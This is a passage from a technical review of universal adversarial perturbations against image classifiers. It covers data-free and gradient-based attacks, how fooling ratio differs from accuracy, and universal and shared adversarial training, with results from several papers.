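An attacker may have only a few suitable images. Against ResNet-152, the NAG generator reached a fooling rate of 61.5% when trained on 1,000 photographs, 73.2% on 2,000, 87.2% on 10,000 and 91.2% on 50,000. Hayes and Danezis used as few as 50 CIFAR-10 images, five per class, and fooled ResNet-101 on 17.1% of the validation set. With a fifth of the training set, they fooled it on 80.2%. Their figures show that the number of images has a large effect when images are very scarce, although they write that it has no significant effect.

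A universal perturbation found with the wrong kind of images can be less effective than one found with no images. Mopuri and Garg ran the 2016 search on photographs from Places-205, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, and used the resulting pattern against GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. It changed 28.2% of the labels, half as many as the pattern they made without images. Given only noise, the 2016 search produced a pattern that did no better than a random one.

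These failures are better explained by that search than by the network, since a later attack succeeded with substitute photographs. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) used images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and reports that Inception-v3 gave 53.4% of ImageNet images the intended label. Poursaeed and colleagues had achieved 52% with ImageNet's own training images.

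*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) describes how an attacker can use only the trained network to synthesise "class impressions", images that stand in for each class. The attacker then trains a generator on these images in place of photographs. On ResNet-152, this gave a fooling ratio of 60.7%, compared with 37.3% for the noise-based method.

### Data-free attacks by 2025

The strongest data-free results come from PSP-UAP, which builds on the 2018 objective and was introduced by Lee, Song and Son (2025) in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*. They noticed that a classifier assigns different labels to different regions of a universal pattern, much as it would to parts of a photograph, so their method uses the unfinished pattern as a source of sample images. It adds noise to the pattern, cuts out regions, and enlarges and distorts them. It then looks for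 a change that strongly activates the classifier's layers on all of these samples, giving more weight to regions that the current pattern affects least.

Lee and colleagues compared it with earlier data-free methods, including Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method, AT-UAP-U (2022) and TRM-UAP (2023). They also compared it with SGA-UAP (2023), which uses ImageNet photographs. All results are for a perturbation budget of 10.

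| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class impressions, 2018 | 89.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% | 75.3% | 73.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 91.1% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| AT-UAP-U, 2022 | 96.7% | 94.5% | 92.9% | 73.2% | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| TRM-UAP, 2023 | 93.5% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 67.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| PSP-UAP, 2025 | 91.8% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 85.7% | 81.4% | 90.0% |
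| SGA-UAP, with photographs | 97.4% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 95.9% |

PSP-UAP leads AT-UAP-U only because of its result on ResNet-152, and it is weaker than some older methods on AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Small differences between rows are not very reliable. For the 2018 objective, Lee and colleagues report 90.0% on VGG-16 and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, whereas the original paper reports 63.1% and 71.4% for its noise version, so the two papers must have used different copies of the networks or different settings.

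The data-free ratio on ResNet-152 rose from 37% to 86%, a change much larger than these uncertainties. The average of 90.0% exceeds the 82.5% that the 2016 attack reached with 10,000 photographs on nearly the same five networks. The lack of data still lowered the ratio by 6 points on average compared with SGA-UAP, from 2 points on VGG-16 to 11 on GoogLeNet. The data-free patterns often did better than SGA-UAP's on networks other than the one attacked. For example, those made for ResNet-152 changed 76% of GoogLeNet's labels, while SGA-UAP's changed 64%.

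The method fails on at least one newer design. It fooled ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022, on 86.6% of images, but DeiT3 on only 9.5%. DeiT3 is a transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another instead of using convolutional layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the objective suits convolutional networks, so DeiT3's low figure may be due to a poor search rather than resistance to universal perturbations.

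### What the weights contain

All of these methods used some images. Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of a pattern to keep, their successors used 1,000 unrelated photographs for the same purpose, and Lee and colleagues chose some settings with 1,000 ImageNet training images. But choosing the best of a few candidates can't supply a pattern's 150,528 values, which came from the weights, as did the single-class patterns of Gupta and colleagues. For convolutional networks trained in the standard way, the weights alone are therefore enough to find most of the weakness.

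A network's weights depend on its training images, and class impressions recover some information about the classes from those weights. A data-free attack therefore removes the attacker's need for data but does not show that the weakness is independent of the training data. It also does not separate the effect of standard training from that of network design, which would require attacking the same design after different kinds of training.

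Lee and colleagues come closest to such a test. Their pattern for ResNet-152 changed 59% to 89% of the labels on four other standard networks, but only 19.8% and 13.1% on two networks that had also trained on perturbed images. But those two networks have different designs, and the researchers didn't compute new patterns for them, so the low rates may partly reflect poor transfer.

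## 2018: gradient-based attacks and the switch to accuracy

In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of network design by training the same design in several ways and running a new attack on each trained network. They needed a faster attack to do this, because training a network against universal perturbations means computing them repeatedly. They also measured the results by accuracy instead of the fooling ratio.

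### Gradient ascent on a shared pattern

The 2016 search corrected its pattern for one image at a time. Shafahi and colleagues instead maximised the average loss directly, over $N$ sample images and with the network's weights held fixed:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i + v, y_i).$$

The search uses the same loss and small batches as standard training, but it adjusts the pattern instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it. Each step adds the current pattern to every image in a batch and computes how the average loss changes with each value of the pattern. It then moves the pattern in the direction that raises this average and clips any value that exceeds the budget. If raising a pixel value increases the loss on some images and lowers it on others, the effects largely cancel, so the pattern grows mainly in directions that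 raise the loss on many images at once.

The strength of the attack depends heavily on how each step is computed. Shafahi and colleagues compared four rules on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 sample images, batches of 128 and a budget of 8. They attacked a wide residual network, whose blocks each add their output to their input. The network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. When each step was proportional to the slope, accuracy fell to 42.6%. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous steps forward, lowered it to 13.1%. Accuracy was 13.3% with Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the slopes, and 13.8% when every value moved by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope. Testing with only the first rule would have made the network seem much more robust than it was.

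Sign steps became the usual choice, but they discard the size of each slope. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a pixel value has a slope of 0.70 on one batch and −0.01 on the next. The two steps cancel, although the slopes add up to 0.69, which favours an increase. The paper's method, listed as SGA-UAP in the comparison of data-free attacks, adds up the slopes from many small batches before taking the sign.

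Liu and colleagues also reran the 2018 attack with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 10. It changed 91% to 96% of the labels on five standard networks, compared with 75% to 87% for the 2016 search in the same tests. With only 500 photographs, the 2018 attack changed 92% of the labels on AlexNet but only 23% on ResNet-152. Shafahi and colleagues had also found, on Inception-V3, that the attack became much stronger once the sample contained more images than ImageNet has classes.

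### A limit on each image's loss

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average. Suppose one pattern raises the loss to 50 on 10 of 100 images and leaves the other 90 at 0.1, for an average of 5.09. Another pattern raises the loss to 6 on 80 images, which means the correct label gets a probability of 0.25%, and leaves the other 20 at 0.1, for an average of 4.82. Maximizing the average loss would therefore favor the pattern that fools 10 images over the one that fools 80.

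Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped the loss on each image at a constant $\beta$:

$$\hat L(\theta, x_i + v, y_i) = \min\{L(\theta, x_i + v, y_i),\ \beta\}.$$

With $\beta = 9$, the averages in the example become 0.99 and 4.82, so the search selects the more damaging pattern. The cap also changes the direction of the search's steps. Once an image's loss exceeds $\beta$, its capped loss is flat, so only the remaining images affect the next step.

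A loss of 9 means the correct label has a probability of about 0.012%. A network that gave all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability would have a loss of 6.9. A much lower cap could exclude images before the network misclassifies them. At $\beta = 3$, for example, an image stops counting when the probability of its correct label falls to 5%, which may still be the highest of the 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues compared caps of 3, 9 and 27 with no cap at all on Inception-V3, repeating each run with five random sets of sample images. The attack was more successful with a cap of 9 than without one.

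### Changed labels and lost accuracy

Capping the loss makes its average a better stand-in for the number of errors, which Shafahi and colleagues wanted to measure. They objected that the fooling ratio counts it as a success for the attacker when a wrong prediction becomes right. The ratio also counts a change from one wrong label to another.

Suppose that a network classifies 70 out of 100 clean images correctly, and compare two invented patterns.

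| Effect on the label | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, becomes wrong | 60 | 66 |
| Right, stays right | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong, becomes right | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong, becomes a different wrong label | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong, stays the same | 10 | 24 |
| **Fooling ratio** | 80% | 72% |
| **Accuracy under the pattern** | 15% | 4% |

Pattern A has the higher fooling ratio because it changes 80 labels, but 20 of those were already wrong. Accuracy falls by 55 percentage points under pattern A and 66 under pattern B, so the two measures rank the patterns in opposite orders.

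Real networks show a gap of similar size. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, report both measures for a standard GoogLeNet with a clean accuracy of 69%. Their pattern changed 88.8% of the labels and cut accuracy to 9.8%, a loss of about 59 points. The 30-point difference comes from images that moved from one wrong label to another and from images that became correct, which offset some of the losses. The choice of measure matters most on ImageNet, where networks misclassify more images before the attack. On the CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, the two measures can differ by at most 9.6 points.

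Like the 2016 search, the gradient attack does not need correct labels. Liu and colleagues instead computed the loss against the network's own predictions on clean images.

The switch to accuracy was never complete. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues compares attacks only by fooling ratio, and Zhang and colleagues still used fooling ratios in 2025 when they took the 2018 attack as a baseline. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) reports accuracy, and its results show how much accuracy still depends on the method used to find the pattern. Across 16 kinds of universal pattern tested on one standard ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 76.1% on clean images to 71.3% with the weakest pattern and 1.9% with the strongest.

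### Standard networks on ImageNet

Shafahi and colleagues attacked several standard ImageNet networks at a budget of 10. They also ran the 2016 search on two of these networks, using the same 5,000 training images and ten passes. The table gives accuracy on the validation images. Inception-V1 is another name for GoogLeNet.

| Network | Clean images | 2016 search | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
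| Inception-V1 | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% |
| Inception-V3 | 78% | no figure | 20.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 76.8% | no figure | 16.4% |
| AlexNet | 56.4% | no figure | 3.9% |

On Inception-V1, the gradient attack took eight minutes and the older search took almost three hours. On VGG-16, they took 16 and 101 minutes. The older search would probably have done better with more passes, since it did more damage to both networks in the replication by Borkar and colleagues. Much of the gradient attack's advantage in the table is therefore its speed, which is necessary for training against the attack.

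The patterns again worked almost as well on new photographs as on the sample. Inception-V1 classified 17.2% of the perturbed sample images correctly and 19.8% of the perturbed validation images. VGG-16's accuracy was slightly lower on the validation images (22.5%) than on the sample (23.1%).

### CIFAR-10 and the 10% mark

The attack that Shafahi and colleagues call their strongest reduced the wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 9.2% at a budget of 8. A pattern that sent every image to a single label would leave exactly 10%, so this pattern can't have done that.

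In other runs in the same paper, the three better step rules left accuracy at 13.1% to 13.8%. In a comparison with the 2016 search, the new attack left 13.9% and the older search 20.0%. Longer computation may explain the lower figure, since the first comparison of step rules shows patterns after 160 steps and the later tests used 400. Either way, the standard network did little better than a program that gives every image the same label.

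On MNIST, a perturbation budget of 76.5 reduced a small network's accuracy from 99.3% to 5.7%. Within the class whose score the pattern raises most, a linear classifier would still correctly classify every image it had classified correctly before. The rarest digit makes up about 9% of the test images, so a linear classifier with 0.7% clean error would keep an accuracy of at least about 8%. The network's accuracy was lower than this, so the same pattern must have favoured different labels on different images.

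Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with their own code and a different search. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 20.2% on their wide residual network and from 94.9% to 20.9% on a smaller network, ResNet-18. On ResNet-18, it fell in every class except "bird", as expected if "bird" was the dominant label. They then computed a separate pattern for each class, and accuracy in every class fell to about 10% or lower. An attacker would need to know each image's class to use these patterns, but the results show that much of the accuracy left under a single pattern remains because all classes must share it.

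### Alternating updates

The same fast search makes it possible to train a network against universal perturbations. Universal adversarial training chooses the weights to minimise the universal risk on the training images, instead of the average loss on clean images. Earlier work had treated this as requiring too much computation, because it seems to require a complete universal pattern for every change of the weights. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) described the problem as a game in which the classifier and the attacker take turns, each responding to everything the other has done so far. An exact version of the method would have to store every past classifier, so the paper used an approximation. In the same year, Mummadi and colleagues proposed shared adversarial training, which recomputes its patterns in several steps for each batch.

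Shafahi and colleagues kept one pattern for the whole of training and alternated between two updates.

1. Add the current pattern to a batch of images and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
2. Find the slope of the loss for each value of the pattern, move the value up or down by the full budget, and clip the result.

The pattern carries over from one batch to the next, so it improves throughout training without a separate search. It can also change quickly. If it starts at zero with a budget of 8, each value is always −8, 0 or +8, and two steps are enough to reverse it. Slower updates, proportional to the gradient, produced a weaker attack during training and left the network relatively vulnerable, so adding just any pattern to the images is not enough to protect it.

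The alternating method takes twice as much computation as standard training because each batch needs one calculation for the weights and another for the pattern. A faster version gets both sets of gradients from the same calculation and updates the weights and the pattern together, which adds almost no computation to standard training.

Shafahi and colleagues computed new universal patterns against each trained network. They also applied a 20-step per-image attack, which recomputes the slopes after each small step. The table gives accuracy for the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 for the universal patterns.

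| Training method | Clean images | Universal pattern | Per-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Shared pattern, alternating | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Shared pattern, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% | no figure |

Training against a shared pattern gave the best accuracy under universal attack, 91.8%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.7 percentage points. Seven-step per-image training lowered clean accuracy by eight points and took four times as much computation as the alternating method, but it protected much better against per-image attacks. The network trained on a shared pattern kept 93.3% accuracy when attacked with the 2016 search, so its resistance isn't limited to the attack used in training.

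The network trained on one-step perturbations scored 95.2% when the attacker used the same one-step method, but a universal pattern cut its accuracy to 51.0%. Accuracy under the worst per-image changes can't be above 51.0%, so the one-step test had missed most of the weakness. The 20-step attack reduced accuracy to zero.

### The same design with different weights

The wide residual network provides a control that the earlier studies lacked, because it was trained in two ways with the same architecture and dataset. Under a universal perturbation, its accuracy was 9.2% after standard training and 91.8% after training against such perturbations. The architecture and data therefore don't make the network vulnerable by themselves. Gradient-based training can find weights that resist universal perturbations when the objective includes them.

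The weak network was slightly more accurate on clean test images, so anyone choosing between the two networks by clean accuracy alone would pick the one that a single pattern can break. In the day and night example, clean performance merely gave no reason to prefer the resistant classifier.

Benz and colleagues replicated the contrast, so it is unlikely to depend on one group's code. They trained wide residual networks both ways on three image datasets and attacked them at a budget of 8.

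| Images | Standard: clean | Standard: attacked | Shared pattern: clean | Shared pattern: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 20.2% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 81.9% | 5.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 97.6% | 49.6% | 89.0% | 81.3% |

Clean accuracy fell more on the two harder datasets, by about six and nine points. Benz and colleagues also found that one shared pattern gives the network too little variety to learn from. When they kept a separate pattern for each class during training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a new universal pattern rose from 89.8% to 94.8%.

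Results on the full ImageNet collection support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Under attack at a budget of 10, a standard AlexNet had 3.9% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for one trained with the alternating method and 28.3% for one trained with the version that needs less computation. But the alternating method lowered clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%, and the attack lowered it by another 7.5 points. AlexNet may be too limited a design to combine high clean accuracy with full resistance, or the training may have been too weak to find the right weights. Shafahi and colleagues also report 7.2% for a standard ResNet-101 under attack and 74.4% for a universally trained one, but they don't make clear whether the second figure is for attacked or clean images.

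In the more recent Democratic Training study on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues took a standard ResNet-50 and continued training it without changing its design. They used at most 5% of the original images, including copies altered so that a few features dominated one of the last layers. They then computed new patterns against the retrained network, with a budget of 10 and a chosen wrong label as the target for each. Accuracy under these patterns was 48.0%, compared with 13.4% before the retraining, and clean accuracy fell by only about two points.

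But changing the objective doesn't help if the new one also leaves out perturbations. Çağatan and colleagues tested seven ResNet-50 networks that had learned most of their weights by self-supervised methods, which train on photographs without labels. Some of these methods train a network to give similar outputs for two differently cropped or recoloured copies of the same picture. Only the final layer, which chooses the class, was trained with labels. Averaged over the 16 kinds of universal pattern, these networks lost 36% to 50% of their clean accuracy, compared with 50% for the standard ResNet-50. The strongest pattern left them with 1.0% to 4.3% accuracy, similar to the standard network's 1.9%.

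## 2018 to 2019: the smallest pattern that breaks a standard network

Shafahi and colleagues fixed the size of the pattern and measured how much accuracy was left. At almost the same time, Mummadi and colleagues instead looked for the smallest pattern that makes a network misclassify 75% of images, first for networks trained the standard way and then for copies retrained to resist attack. In their paper, presented in 2019 at ICCV, another leading computer vision conference, they state that standard training gives little protection against universal perturbations.

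### Three citations for one sentence

Mummadi and colleagues prove that the universal risk lies between the expected risk and the adversarial risk. Standard training minimises the expected risk, which is only a lower bound on the universal risk. They then write that this "does confer only little robustness against (universal) perturbations", citing the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, DeepFool, and the attack of Carlini and Wagner in support.

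With "universal" in brackets, the sentence claims both that standard networks have little robustness against perturbations and that they have little against universal ones. The three works show only the first, because all three attacks compute a new change for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues come closest to showing the second. They remark that harmful directions carry over from one image to another, but they didn't measure this on a deep network.

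The adversarial risk is only an upper bound on the universal risk, so the failure of per-image attacks would have refuted the universal claim, but their success doesn't establish it. For example, Shafahi and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks on one-step perturbations. Like the standard network, both had 0% accuracy under a 20-step per-image attack, but they classified 51% and 57% of images correctly under a universal pattern, compared with 9.2% for the standard network.

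Mummadi and colleagues do cite direct evidence in their introduction. They credit the 2016 study by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and the 2018 data-free attack of Mopuri and colleagues with showing that universal perturbations mislead standard models on most inputs. Further on, they list all five works together as examples of attacks, so the choice of citations for the later sentence may be a slip. Their own measurements on standard networks also support the claim directly.

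### Searching by halves

Let $S(\varepsilon)$ contain every pattern whose values all lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, and let each misclassified image count as a loss of 1. Universal robustness at an error rate $\delta$ is then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{uni}}(\delta) = \min\{\varepsilon : R_{\text{uni}}(\theta, S(\varepsilon)) \ge \delta\}.$$

A larger budget allows every pattern that a smaller one allows, so the worst error rate can't fall as the budget grows. There is therefore a single threshold, which a binary search can approximate. The search starts in the middle of the range from 0 to 255. If it finds a pattern that causes 75% error, it continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. Ten trials narrow the range to 255/1,024, or about a quarter of a step.

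The result for the standard CIFAR-10 network was 14.94, which is 60 of these small units. To reach this value, the search must have succeeded at 127.5, 63.75, 31.9 and 15.9, then failed at 7.97, 11.95 and 13.95, succeeded at 14.94, and failed at 14.44 and 14.69.

Each trial is a complete attack that starts from a random pattern and takes 200 sign steps on 5,000 validation images, 16 at a time. The first step is about a tenth of the budget, and each later step is 2.5% shorter than the last. The steps add up to four times the budget, enough for a pixel value to cross its permitted range twice. Mummadi and colleagues then tested the finished pattern on 512 other images, so 75% error means 384 mistakes, with a sampling error of about two percentage points.

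The result is only an upper bound on the true robustness. A pattern that causes 75% error at 14.94 proves that the network breaks at that size, but a failed trial at 7.97 may have missed a pattern that works. The search never returns to the half it has ruled out, so if a pattern of 6 steps would have been enough and the trial at 7.97 missed it, the final answer cannot be below 7.97.

### Two standard networks

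The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, with wider layers than usual. After standard training, it classified 93.25% of clean test images correctly. The paper's text gives its universal robustness as 14.9 out of 255, or 5.9% of the scale. The pattern looks like fine-grained noise and is barely visible on a photograph.

For ImageNet, Mummadi and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,000 classes, with 258,601 training images and 10,000 validation images. A wide residual network reached 77.57% accuracy on clean images, and a pattern of size 8.4, or 3.3% of the scale, broke it. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the network was weaker. It already misclassified 22% of clean images, so the pattern had to add only about 53 points of error, compared with 68 on CIFAR-10. The images are also much larger, so more small changes can add up. Mummadi and colleagues report that when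 the standard network misclassified a perturbed photograph, it almost always gave the same wrong class, although the attack didn't target a particular class.

The ImageNet result fits the measurements at a fixed budget. All six standard ImageNet networks that Shafahi and colleagues tested were less than 25% accurate under a pattern of size 10, so by the 75% measure their robustness is also below 10. The damage grows quickly in this range. In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on all 1,000 classes, aiming each pattern at a chosen label. The network gave that label on 27% of images at a budget of 5, 71% at 10 and 91% at 15.

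Whether 14.9 or 8.4 counts as "little robustness" depends on what a network of the same design could achieve. To find out, Mummadi and colleagues continued training the two standard networks on perturbed images.

### Heaps of images

Adversarial training lowers the adversarial risk, which is an upper bound on the universal risk but often a loose one. It makes the network resist perturbations that each work on only one image, which reduces clean accuracy and isn't needed to defend against universal attacks. Training on the universal risk directly would avoid this, but would require a full universal attack for every batch. Shared adversarial training is a compromise between these two methods.

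A batch in the CIFAR-10 experiments has 128 images. Ordinary adversarial training computes 128 separate changes for it. Shared adversarial training splits the batch into groups, called heaps, and computes one pattern for each heap by maximising the average loss over its images. The number of images in a heap is the sharedness, $s$. With $s = 8$ the batch needs 16 patterns, and with $s = 64$ it needs two. The corresponding risk is an average over randomly drawn heaps:

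$$R^{(s)}_{\text{heap}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v \in S}\ \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} L(\theta, x_i + v, y_i)\Big].$$

With $s = 1$ this is the adversarial risk. Each doubling of the heap can only lower it:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = R^{(1)}_{\text{heap}} \ge R^{(2)}_{\text{heap}} \ge R^{(4)}_{\text{heap}} \ge \dots \ge R_{\text{uni}}.$$

To see why, we can join two heaps of $s$ images into one of $2s$. The worst pattern for the large heap is also available to each small heap, which may have an even worse pattern of its own. The last inequality holds because every heap can use the worst universal pattern.

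The tint classifier from the day and night example shows how fast the bound tightens. A shift of 5 in either direction gives every photograph in a heap the same label, so the attacker picks the label that is correct for fewer of them. If each photograph is equally likely to show day or night, and the two exceptional scenes are left out, the error rates are as follows.

| Photographs sharing a shift | Error rate under the worst shift |
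|---|---|
| 1 (adversarial risk) | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 8 | 64% |
| 64 | 55% |
| All (universal risk) | 50% |

A pattern made for 64 images is still not a universal perturbation, because it may work on those 64 and few others. This is why the heap risk stays above the universal risk. But the pattern takes little time to compute. An epoch (one pass over the training images) took 189 seconds with heaps, the same as with ordinary adversarial training.

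The training objective mixes the heap risk with the clean loss,

$$\sigma\, R^{(s)}_{\text{heap}} + (1-\sigma)\, R_{\text{exp}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the weight of the perturbed images. Like Shafahi and colleagues, Mummadi and colleagues capped the loss of each image in the attack, but much lower, at 1.61. An image stops counting once the probability of its correct label falls to 20%.

### What retraining gained

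On CIFAR-10, they retrained ResNet20 for 65 epochs with every combination of three heap sizes (1, 8 and 64 images), nine training budgets from 2 to 26, and four values of $\sigma$. They measured clean accuracy and universal robustness for each of the 108 resulting networks. The table pairs settings with similar clean accuracy and includes selected results from the ImageNet subset, where the larger heaps contained 32 images.

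| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest budget found for 75% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 93.36% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 92.16% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 92.12% | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 89.70% | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 89.94% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Standard | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared | 77.41% | 14.9 |
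| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adversarial | 74.83% | 20.2 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared | 75.22% | 19.7 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adversarial | 71.84% | 23.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared | 72.74% | 25.6 |

The second row matters most for the claim about standard training. The retrained ResNet20 is as accurate on clean images as the standard one, but the smallest pattern found to break it is about 50% larger. On ImageNet, the smallest pattern found is more than 75% larger after retraining, and accuracy falls by 0.16 points. Standard training had therefore produced networks that were less robust than they could have been with almost the same clean accuracy. When accuracy falls by three to five points, the measured robustness triples on both datasets.

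Most of that gain comes from training on perturbed images, whether or not the perturbations are shared. In one CIFAR-10 setting, ordinary adversarial training with a budget of only 2 nearly doubled the robustness, to 28.1. Mummadi and colleagues estimate that sharing adds about 5 steps at the same clean accuracy, but in the table its lead ranges from 0 to 6.

Leads of that size are hard to separate from noise. In one series of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, measured robustness went from 55.8 to 93.3 and back to 63.8 as the training budget rose from 18 to 22 to 26. In a series on ImageNet, it fell from 23.9 to 13.9 as the budget rose from 6 to 10. Some of this may be real variation between networks, but a search that misses a good pattern early on would produce the same jumps. The threefold gains are too large to be explained this way.

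Another problem with the highest CIFAR-10 figures is that patterns of about that size can hide the object from people too. Mummadi and colleagues show a cat under patterns of increasing size, up to 46 steps, and under the largest ones a person couldn't recognize it. The 44.1 figure is therefore close to the size at which a wrong answer is no longer a failure of the network.

### Street scenes

Mummadi and colleagues also retrained a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of one particular other street, whatever photograph it was given. They counted the attack as a success if 95% of pixels matched. The two retrained networks did about equally well on clean photographs, and slightly worse than the standard one.

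| Training | Size of a change made for one image | Size of a universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 3 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared, heaps of 5 | 5.9 | 111.7 |

The retrained networks rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Shared training left the network easier to fool with a change made for one photograph but much harder to fool with a universal pattern. This is a second reason the three per-image citations can't settle the universal claim, since per-image results can be wrong even about which of two networks better resists universal patterns.

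Mummadi and colleagues explain the reversal by what each attacker can do. An attacker who knows the photograph can add traces of the target street and also weaken what is there, for instance by blurring the edges of windowsills. A universal pattern can only add, because it can't erase edges whose positions aren't known in advance. A pattern shared by several images has nearly the same limitation, so training on such patterns mainly teaches the network to ignore additions. The explanation fits the pictures they show, but they didn't test it separately.

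### Training as a game

For comparison, Mummadi and colleagues ran two earlier defences on CIFAR-10. The first, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, fine-tunes a network on ready-made patterns. The second, from *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* by Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, treats training as a contest between a "classifier" and a "conman".

The method builds on fictitious play, a 1951 algorithm for games in which both sides move at once. Each player gives equal weight to all of the opponent's past moves. The conman looks for the pattern that does the most damage on average to all earlier classifiers, and the classifier trains on the clean images and all earlier patterns. The final answer comes from a classifier chosen at random from all of them.

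Instead of storing them all, Pérolat and colleagues train a single network to replace the collection. Its loss averages the losses of all past rounds, so the clean images, which were part of every round, keep the largest weight. In the third round, for example, the clean images get 71% of the weight, the first pattern 21% and the second 8%. This weighting prevents the network from forgetting old patterns but makes it slow to adapt to new ones.

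In their tests, at a budget of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100, the standard network did badly under fresh universal patterns, while the one trained by the game kept much of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost all of it on CIFAR-100. They were surprised that ordinary adversarial training gave no robustness on CIFAR-10, and attributed this to the large budget. The budget can't be the whole reason, because Mummadi and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet20 withstood their search at 16 even though it was trained at a budget of only 2. The two groups used different networks and training schedules, and neither isolated the cause.

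In Mummadi and colleagues' comparison, both older defences gave less robustness for the same clean accuracy than adversarial training with or without sharing. They were also far slower, at 3,118 seconds per epoch for the fine-tuning and 3,840 for the game. Mummadi and colleagues repeated the test with the DeepFool-based search of 2016, at a fixed budget of 20, to check that the ranking didn't depend on their own attack. Shared training with heaps of 64 again did better than both older defences.

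The comparison is less fair to the game than to the fine-tuning. Pérolat and colleagues computed their patterns by gradient ascent, whereas the replication by Mummadi and colleagues used the slow 2016 search on the full training set, which must account for much of the 3,840 seconds. The replication also drew on all past patterns with equal probability, unlike the original loss. Mummadi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't copy the exact set-up, but they report a balance of accuracy and robustness similar to the original's.

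### How loose the bounds are

Later attacks suggest that the measured budgets are too large. In 2025, Sun and colleagues ran the 2018 attack and SGA, a gradient-aggregation attack from 2023, against the same six standard networks, with a chosen wrong label as the target. Average accuracy was 27.3% under the older attack and 11.9% under SGA. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 38.8% and 14.7%. A binary search using the older attack would have counted the GoogLeNet trial as a failure and moved on to larger budgets, whereas a search using SGA would have counted it as a success.

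Metzen, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, reached a similar conclusion about retrained networks in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*. He and two colleagues attacked networks for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at a budget of 20. They used 2,500 steps instead of 200, tried 21 combinations of step size and momentum, and started some searches from a faint copy of a real photograph instead of random noise. Every variant cut the standard network's accuracy from 55% to 3% or 4%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 48% to 33% when the search started from noise, and to 21% under the strongest attack.

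A weak attack can make a retrained network look much more robust than it is, so 28.1 and 44.1 are probably too high. Sun and colleagues' findings suggest that 14.9 and 8.4 are too high as well, and it isn't clear which would drop more under a better search. The exact factor of three is therefore uncertain. But better attacks can only strengthen the claim about standard training, because each smaller pattern they find lowers the bound on a standard network's robustness. The 2021 paper doesn't show how shared training would perform, because the researchers found no stable settings for it against universal perturbations.

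### Why 14.9 and 8 can both be right

Shafahi and colleagues' standard network on CIFAR-10 had an error rate above 85% at a budget of 8. Mummadi and colleagues report that ResNet20 needs a budget of 14.9 to reach 75% error, and the reconstructed trials show that their search fell short of 75% at 7.97. So on the same dataset and at nearly the same budget, only Shafahi and colleagues' attack pushed a standard network's error above 75%.

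The two results are compatible, because each proves only that a damaging pattern of a certain size exists for a certain network. A smaller one could also exist. But the gap between the two sizes is wide, and several differences between the experiments could have contributed to it.

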